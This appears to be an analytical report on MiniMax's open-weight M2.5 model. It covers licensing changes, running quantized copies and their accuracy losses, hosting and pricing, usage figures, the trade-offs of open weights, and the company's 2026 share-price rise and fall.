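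| | M2.5, modified MIT | M2.5, model licence | M2.7 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed | Only with written permission | Allowed after a one-time notice, but permission needed if the products earn over $20 million a year |
| Name that businesses must display | "MiniMax M2.5" | None | "Built with MiniMax M2.7" | "Built with MiniMax M3" |
| Military use | Not mentioned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

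Ryan Lee of MiniMax wrote in a Hugging Face discussion that the company changed the licence for M2.7 because outside hosts had been offering its models compressed too far or with the wrong prompt format, and users blamed MiniMax for the poor results. Lee also wrote that colleagues had disagreed about whether to release M2.7's weights at all, and conceded that "modified MIT" had been a poor name for the new terms.

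Several users replied that MiniMax could deal with bad hosts by enforcing its trademark, without restricting everyone else. This is a good answer to the problem of quality, but it doesn't address Lee's other aim, "business sustainability", because a careful host can still take MiniMax's customers without paying it anything.

One user feared that a bug fix written with M2.7 could make Linux unlawful to use commercially. That seems overstated. The licence restricts use of the model and works derived from it, but it makes no explicit claim to code the model writes, and it expressly allows personal use for coding. A company whose programmers use M2.7 at work would probably still need permission.

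MiniMax relaxed the licence terms for M3, and users thanked the company in *Thank you team for the improved license*. M2.5 kept its original terms, and it is the only one of M2.5, M2.7 and M3 that a large company can use commercially without asking permission. On NVIDIA's developer forum, in *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, one user suggested trying to recreate M2.7's improvements from M2.5.

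### Running M2.5 on one's own machines

**Quantization** compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Most of the following figures come from the MiniMax M2.5 guide by Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models. The 6.5-bit row comes from inferencerlabs' *MiniMax M2.5 MLX Q6.5*.

| Bits per weight | Memory | Machine | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 457 GB | Not given | Not given |
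| 8 | 243 GB | Mac with 256 GB | 10 or more |
| 6.5 | about 186 GB | Mac with 512 GB | about 39 |
| 3 | 101 GB | Mac with 128 GB | about 20 or more |
| 3 | 101 GB | PC with 96 GB and a 16 GB graphics card | 25 or more |

The 16-bit version offers little benefit. MiniMax released most of the weights at 8 bits, so expanding them to 16 doubles the memory they need without adding any precision.

On the 128 GB Mac, the 3-bit version's weights leave at most 27 GB for the operating system and the attention keys and values. If 20 GB of that is free for keys and values stored at 16 bits, the context can hold about 79,000 tokens, or 40% of M2.5's window. Unsloth's example commands limit the context to 16,384 tokens, which is very little for a coding agent.

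Speed is the other limit. A repair that requires 60,000 tokens of output takes about 50 minutes on the Mac, compared with 10 on M2.5-Lightning. A desktop machine can therefore suit a single programmer who doesn't mind waiting. A company with many users needs data-centre processors, and NVIDIA lists its H100, H200, H20 and B200 as supported.

MiniMax recommends running the model with SGLang, vLLM, Transformers or KTransformers. People with desktop machines mostly need other programs, such as llama.cpp for Unsloth's files or MLX for Apple hardware.

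### What compression costs

M2.5's performance suffers badly when it is compressed. The best evidence comes from The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, in which Benjamin Marie tested the original model and several compressed copies on the same 750 questions: 500 on general knowledge, 50 on graduate-level science, 100 on programming and 100 on mathematics.

The best 4-bit copy scored 6.0 points below the original and made 22.8% more errors, according to Unsloth's summary. That works out to about 74% right for the original and 68% for the copy, a difference of some 45 questions. Other 4-bit copies from Unsloth made 33% to 35% more errors than the original. One 2-bit copy did about as well as these, so bit count alone is a poor guide to quality.

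In the same tests, errors rose far less for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters. Unsloth compressed one copy to less than 2 bits per weight by reducing most of the weights to three possible values, and that copy's errors rose by only 18.4%, less than M2.5's did at 4 bits.

*MiniMax M3 GGUF Quantization* (Marie, 2026) suggests that the reason is M2.5's lack of a shared expert, which would process every token. M3 has shared experts, and software can keep them at high precision while compressing the rest of the model. M3 shrank from 852 GB to about 150 GB and kept most of its accuracy. The explanation is plausible but untested, since M3 differs from M2.5 in many other ways, including size.

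Marie also had the models always pick the most probable token. MiniMax recommends random sampling, so the loss in ordinary use could be larger or smaller. None of these questions involved an agent working through a long task. A company planning to use a compressed copy for coding should first compare it with the 8-bit original on repairs to its own code.

FriendliAI lists a 4-bit version made with software from the chip company AMD. The published evaluation of this version uses GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. A model can do well on these even if reducing it to 4 bits has made it much worse at programming.

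### Why nobody can download M2.5-Lightning

M2.5 and M2.5-Lightning differ only in speed, according to MiniMax's model card on Hugging Face, so Lightning is a faster way of serving the same weights. *MiniMax Releases M2.5 Model* calls Lightning a "closed version", which wrongly suggests a second, better set of weights.

People with enough hardware can therefore try to reach the same speed with the public files. They may need more or better processors than MiniMax does, because those files seem to lack the modules that draft several tokens at once.

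### Who hosts it and how much people used it

Most customers who avoid MiniMax's own service will use another host. NVIDIA began hosting MiniMax M2.5 on 26 February 2026. Its model pages describe M2.5 as ready for commercial use and MiniMax M3 as for non-commercial use only.

Microsoft offers M2.5 in Foundry, its catalogue of AI models, but another company, Fireworks AI, runs it. According to Microsoft's *FW-MiniMax-M2.5*, customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems, and Foundry's commitments about where data stays don't apply. Amazon's coding tool Kiro added experimental support for M2.5 at a quarter of its standard credit rate, according to Kiro's *MiniMax M2.5 now available as open weight model option*.

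Hosts also compete on price. In April 2026, the routing service OpenRouter listed MiniMax M2.5 at $0.118 per million input tokens and $0.99 per million output tokens, both below MiniMax's own prices. These lower prices may not save money if the host doesn't discount cached input. Without that discount, the long SWE-bench repair from the price comparison costs up to $0.53 at the OpenRouter prices, compared with $0.36 on MiniMax's standard service with 90% of the input cached.

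OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models and hosts, and its figures are the best public measure of M2.5's early popularity:

- Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported on 25 February that M2.5 had processed 2.45 trillion tokens in a week, mostly because of coding. This put it first on the service.
- CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, gave about 1.7 trillion for the week on 28 February, still well ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 997 billion.
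- KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage* put the total for February at 4.55 trillion, compared with 4.02 trillion for Kimi K2.5.

The two weekly figures probably cover different periods. Usage may have fallen after the initial excitement, or the later count may cover an incomplete week.

Trillions of tokens represent less work than they seem to, because agents resend their history at every step. At MiniMax's average of 3.52 million tokens per SWE-bench task, 2.45 trillion tokens would cover about 700,000 such tasks. OpenRouter served more than 5 million developers in late 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), but its figures leave out people who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI and people who run models themselves. M2.5's lead there shows that it was popular with developers who switch easily between models. Newer open-weight models took share from it later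 in the year.

People were still downloading the weights in late August, more than six months after the release, when Hugging Face showed 605,261 downloads for the previous month. The number of users could be much lower, since one company's servers may download the same files many times. The download count excludes compressed copies that others publish on their own pages.

### Copies that MiniMax can't take back

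For customers, the strongest argument for open weights is privacy. The shop can run M2.5 in its own building and never send its code or customer records to MiniMax, Microsoft or anyone else. It can also keep the same version for years, even if every host drops it.

Open weights also help researchers. Marie could measure the effects of compression only because the weights were public, and nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with Claude Opus 4.6. The price competition on OpenRouter also depends on open weights, although it takes business from MiniMax, which paid for the training.

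The disadvantage is that MiniMax can't correct or withdraw a copy once someone has it. Its fix for the missing names never reached those copies, and a fix for a dangerous fault wouldn't either. The licence requires people to delete the model if they breach its terms, but MiniMax can't see who is running it privately.

Users can also remove safeguards. Requests to a private copy don't pass through any filters on MiniMax's servers, and the copy's owner can rewrite its standing instructions. The same kind of further training that adapts M2.5 to the shop's code can also train it to accept requests it used to refuse. There seems to be no public study of what M2.5 can do after such training. Even without it, M2.5 rarely refused requests in the one detailed safety test, so removing its safeguards may matter less than for a model that refuses more often.

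By December 2026, people could download much stronger models, so withdrawing M2.5 would prevent little harm even if it were possible. The decision to release weights matters more for M4, and MiniMax is handling that release more carefully. The planned safety evaluations will include third-party ones, according to TrustList's listing for MiniMax M4. MiniMax has also reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and will give a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions. Further training might restore some of these abilities, so the evaluations will be much more informative if the testers try that before the weights are public.

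## The rise in MiniMax's share price

MiniMax's shares closed about 25% higher on 16 February 2026, two trading days after the company announced M2.5. By 10 March they cost more than seven times the January offer price of HK$165. M2.5 probably explains most of the jump on 16 February but a much smaller part of the whole rise. By December the shares were back below HK$165.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | What had happened |
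|---|---|---|
| 9 January | HK$345 | First day of trading |
| 5 February | HK$486 | A week before M2.5 |
| 13 February | about HK$680 | The day after the M2.5 announcement |
| 16 February | about HK$850 | Last session before the Lunar New Year holiday |
| 10 March | HK$1,220 | Boom in the agent platform OpenClaw |
| 18 March | HK$1,330, during trading | Peak, on the day MiniMax released M2.7 |
| 18 June | HK$497.60 | M3's launch and price cut |
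| 10 July | HK$268.60 | End of selling restrictions, and a new share sale |
| 26 August | HK$303 | Half-year results |
| 22 October | HK$160.70 | Fall below the offer price |
| 23 November | HK$97.40, during trading | Record low the same morning |
| 4 December | about HK$155 | M4's launch the day before |

The approximate prices follow from reported percentage changes.

### From 12 to 16 February

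MiniMax announced M2.5 on a Thursday. Its shares must have risen that day and on Friday, because Kwok, in the Reuters market note *BUZZ-China's MiniMax surges to record after M2.5 AI model release*, counted the following Monday as the third straight day of gains. Monday's gain was the largest of the three. Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026) put MiniMax's gain for the week at about 40% as of Friday afternoon, though some of that may have come before the announcement.

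MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 30% on Monday 16 February before closing up 25%, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026). Kwok recorded a price of HK$854.50 during the session, up 25.7%, which puts Friday's close at about HK$680. Zhipu, the other Chinese model developer that had listed in January, gained 4.7% that day. The Hang Seng Index, which tracks Hong Kong's largest companies, had risen only 3.9% since the start of the year.

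If MiniMax had risen only as much as Zhipu, each share would have gained about HK$32 instead of HK$170. The company had about 313.6 million shares, so the extra HK$138 per share added about HK$43 billion ($5.5 billion) to its market value. M2.5 is the most obvious reason for the extra gain. Ke Yan, head of research at DZT Research in Singapore, told Bloomberg that the model performed very close to Claude Opus 4.6 on several benchmarks, including the one for software engineering.

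But Zhipu is an awkward comparison, because its own new model had just sent its shares up. *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that they closed 29% higher on 12 February after the release of GLM-5. They had gained about 120% over the week. Some investors may have sold Zhipu shares at a profit on Monday and bought MiniMax shares with the money. From 5 to 16 February MiniMax's shares rose about 75%, which is less than Zhipu's gain in a single week. Both companies' shares jumped after their own releases, so investors were clearly reacting to new models, but they were also buying shares in almost any company that looked like a Chinese AI developer.

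MiniMax's shares could also move this much without M2.5. Kwok described Monday's gain as on course to be the largest since 27 January, so the shares had risen even more that day, two weeks before the announcement. On 5 February they fell from HK$532 to HK$486, according to Google Finance's *MiniMax Group Inc*.

### A small number of tradable shares

One reason for these swings is that few of MiniMax's shares could be traded. The company's *Global Offering* document offered 25.4 million shares, about 8% of the total, and some buyers had agreed not to sell for six months. Before July, investors could freely trade less than 6% of the shares, according to *写在MiniMax解禁日，集齐了「大行、赛道、产品」三大拐点*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体.

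On 16 February, for example, the shares were at one point up 13.5% at HK$771.50, with HK$973 million of trades so far that day, according to Deep News' *MINIMAX-WP Shares Surge Over 14% to Record High*. Those trades covered about 1.3 million shares, or 0.4% of the company, but the market value had risen by almost HK$29 billion, about thirty times the value of the trades. The rise was so much larger because market value is the latest price multiplied by the total number of shares, including those that nobody could sell.

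The sector was also popular with investors after the rush of releases before the holiday, and they were still waiting for a new model from DeepSeek. Few other companies offered a direct investment in Chinese language models. When trading resumed on 20 February, MiniMax rose by as much as 16% while Alibaba and Tencent fell. In *Chinese AI start-ups surge after holiday in rotation from Big Tech*, Cha quotes an investment strategist who saw money moving from the big internet companies into "pure AI names".

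JPMorgan named MiniMax and Zhipu its top picks in the week of the M2.5 launch. Morgan Stanley, Jefferies and UBS then began covering MiniMax with the equivalent of "buy" ratings, and Taipei Times (2026) reported that such ratings were fuelling optimism about the shares. UBS set a target of HK$1,000 when the shares were at HK$926. However, the share price was often above analysts' targets. The broker Guotai Haitong began coverage around 16 February with a target of HK$620, well below the market price, so its report is unlikely to have caused that day's rise.

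M2.5's contribution on 16 February was therefore probably large, but thin trading magnified it. Some of it was also short-lived. Liu (2026) reported in *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* that the shares rose 9.1% on the company's annual results to close at HK$821 on 3 March. That puts the previous day's close at about HK$752, by which point the shares had lost more than half of their 16 February gain.

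### OpenClaw in March

The shares made their largest gains in Hong Kong dollars on 9 and 10 March, when they rose 23.8% and then 22.4%, from about HK$806 to HK$1,220. *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally* (Jiang, 2026) links the rise to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running AI agents that had become very popular with developers. OpenClaw supported MiniMax's models directly, and on 26 February MiniMax had launched MaxClaw, a cloud assistant built on OpenClaw.

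M2.5 may have contributed here too. Agents use a lot of tokens, so a boom in agents helps a company that sells tokens cheaply, and M2.5 was the model MiniMax was selling. But Zhipu or Moonshot could serve the same agents, and MiniMax also released new speech and music products on 9 March. A simple comparison, like the one with Zhipu on 16 February, can't separate these causes.

### The business behind the price

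At the close on 10 March, MiniMax was worth about HK$383 billion ($49 billion), or about 620 times the $79.0 million in revenue it had just reported for 2025 (MiniMax, 2026). Morgan Stanley expected revenue of around $700 million in 2027, and the company's market value was about 70 times that forecast.

MiniMax's revenue was 158.9% higher in 2025 than in 2024. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 25.4%. After research and other costs, it had an adjusted net loss of $250.9 million, more than three times its revenue.

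Its official net loss was much larger, at nearly $1.9 billion, but almost $1.6 billion of that came from changes in the value of financial instruments, mainly preferred shares held by early investors. Those shares counted as debt under accounting rules, so the recorded debt grew as the company became more valuable, although MiniMax paid nothing out. This stopped when the preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing.

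Customers were using the models more. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that average daily token use of the M2 series in February was more than six times December's level, and that use through its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, had grown more than tenfold. M2.5 was available for only the last 17 days of February, so M2.1 must account for some of the growth. Token use is also a poor measure of income, because agents reread their history and those tokens are billed at a steep discount.

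MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports half-year revenue of $116.6 million, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Gross profit was $20.8 million, a margin of 17.9%.

钛媒体's *MiniMax 的中报魔术* reports that second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue, which makes the first quarter about $41 million and the second about $75 million. M2.5 was MiniMax's newest text model for about five weeks of the first quarter. Even if M2.5 had earned all $41 million, that would be less than 1% of the $5.5 billion that MiniMax's market value gained on 16 February over and above Zhipu's rise. Investors were paying for sales they expected years later from models that did not yet exist.

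The company prefers to quote annualized revenue, which projects the current rate of sales over a full year. This figure was $150 million in February, about $300 million in April and more than $800 million in August, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax最值钱的东西不在财报里*. Some Chinese commentators suspect that MiniMax multiplies one week's revenue by 52, which would let a single good week inflate the figure. The February and April figures are fairly consistent with quarterly revenue, which works out at about $165 million a year for the first quarter and about $300 million for the second. The August figure can't be confirmed until the second-half accounts are available.

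### How free weights bring in money

MiniMax gives away M2.5's weights but charges for running them. If the online shop ran the model itself, it would have to pay for a large machine even overnight, when nobody is fixing bugs. Most customers find it easier to pay MiniMax by the token or through a subscription.

The free weights act as advertising for that service. Developers can test the model without a contract, toolmakers add support for it, and customers worried about being locked in know that other hosts can run the same files. This seems to have worked. By the summer MiniMax counted more than two million business customers and developers, about ten times as many as at the end of 2025. Its platform for developers and businesses brought in $73.9 million in the first half of 2026, up from $9.2 million a year earlier, and overtook the consumer apps as the main source of revenue.

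MiniMax charges about $0.36 for the example repair of the shop's code on standard M2.5. It hasn't published M2.5's margin, but Bank of America's analysts reported that M2.7's margin after running costs eventually exceeded 40%, according to 钛媒体. At 40%, MiniMax would keep about 14 cents from the repair. It would need about two billion such repairs to cover the $297 million it spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

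Open weights also make it harder to raise prices, because other hosts can undercut MiniMax. Customers can also switch to a rival's model by changing a few settings. MiniMax's managers told investors that "the model is the product", meaning that business customers choose whichever model works better and costs less. The fall in gross margin, from 25.4% in 2025 to 17.9%, fits this. The shift towards business customers should have raised the margin, since selling model access has usually had a higher margin than the consumer apps. 钛媒体 concludes that MiniMax achieved much of its growth by charging low prices. Management expects the margin to recover in the second half of the year, partly because of lower running costs.

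Open weights can also create work that MiniMax doesn't sell directly. 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) suggests that once M4's weights are public, a bank could train the model further on its own checks of formulas and data sources. MiniMax would earn from this only if the bank ran the model on MiniMax's service or paid for a licence.

### Why the shares fell

In April, MiniMax's shares were up more than 470% from the offer price (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June, China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) still valued the company at about HK$263.5 billion, or about HK$840 a share. By 17 June the shares were at HK$443, judging from the next day's rise to HK$497.60 in Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026).

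MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June at twice M2.7's price per token, and its shares closed 15.7% lower that day. By mid-June, MiniMax had permanently halved the price. JPMorgan, which had made MiniMax a top pick in February, cut its rating to neutral on the grounds that the market had not accepted the price increase. For a company whose value rested on future profits, the failed increase was worse news than a weak benchmark score, because it suggested that customers would leave rather than pay more.

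Early investors had agreed to a **lock-up**, a promise not to sell for a set period, which expired on 9 July for about 146 million shares. The tradable part of the company could now grow from under 6% to about half. The shares fell 18%, even though Alibaba and the games company miHoYo had said they would keep theirs and the founders had extended their own lock-up by a year. Investors had less reason to pay a premium for scarcity, and more lock-ups were due to expire in October and in January 2027.

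But the lock-up can't be the main reason for the whole fall. By 18 June, three weeks before the lock-up ended, the shares had already dropped 63% from their peak.

On 10 July MiniMax announced that it would sell 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each, for HK$9.54 billion, and the share price fell another 9.8%, according to *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* (Liu, 2026). MiniMax completed the sale on 14 July. The drop from HK$854.50 in February to HK$268 was not due to a share split, in which a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones. Public Technologies' *MiniMax Group files HKEX next-day disclosure return* (2026) gives 232.5 million Class A shares before the sale, and MiniMax's *截至二零二六年十月三十一日止月份之股份发行人的证券变动月报表* (2026), a monthly filing, lists another 81.1 million Class B shares. Together they make 313.6 million shares, the number that February's market value implies.

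The new shares made up 10.2% of the enlarged company, so an investor who had owned 1% before the sale owned about 0.9% afterwards. This dilution hurt existing investors, but much less than the fall in the share price did. MiniMax still got a better price than at its listing, when the same number of shares at HK$165 would have raised HK$5.87 billion. The early enthusiasm therefore helped to pay for later models, though far less than it might have, since the sale would have raised about HK$30 billion at the 16 February price.

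Alongside the shares, MiniMax sold HK$6.5 billion of **convertible bonds**, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The bonds pay no interest and fall due in 2027, according to Davis Polk's *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds*. The exchange price is HK$335 a share, according to Maples Group, a law firm that also worked on the deal. If the shares stay near HK$155, lenders will want their money back rather than shares, and repaying the full amount would take more than a quarter of the roughly $3 billion in cash that MiniMax reported in August. The company said it would put 80% of the combined proceeds into computing infrastructure and model research, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026).

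MiniMax's shares fell again when its rival Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July, losing about 25% in two trading days and touching HK$193.10. They recovered to HK$303 by the half-year results, but analysts no longer agreed on their value, with price targets ranging from JPMorgan's HK$260 to Goldman Sachs' HK$860. UBS had cut its target from HK$1,000 in February to HK$500.

On 22 October the shares closed at HK$160.70, below the offer price. 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) attributes the fall to a long wait for a highly capable new model and a wider fall in technology shares. 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) also cites price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and a poor reception for M3.1 Flash, the cheap model MiniMax had released three days earlier.

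Investors had changed their minds about MiniMax in particular, not just about Chinese AI. That day MiniMax was as much as 88% below its peak and Zhipu 85% below its own, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026), but Zhipu did not peak until June, after MiniMax had been falling for months. Compared with 13 February, the day after the M2.5 announcement, Zhipu was down only about 9%, from a high of HK$492 to a low of HK$447, while MiniMax was down 76%.

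The shares kept falling, to HK$97.40 on 23 November, as 东方财富网's *MINIMAX-W(00100)早盘跌超7%* (2026) reported. February's pattern then recurred on a smaller scale with M4. Rumours of the model lifted the shares by 19% on 3 December. A fund manager quoted in now財經's *【港股今日睇】ＭＩＮＩＭＡＸ否極泰來？* thought that short sellers were buying back shares, and saw no clear improvement in the business. The next morning the shares reached HK$195.80, up almost 48%, before closing up about 17%, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026).

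At that close of about HK$155, MiniMax is worth roughly $7 billion, or nine times the annualized revenue it claimed for August. On 10 March its market value was more than 300 times the annualized revenue it claimed for February. An investor who bought at that price would have lost 87% by December, while MiniMax's annualized revenue, by its own count, had grown more than fivefold.
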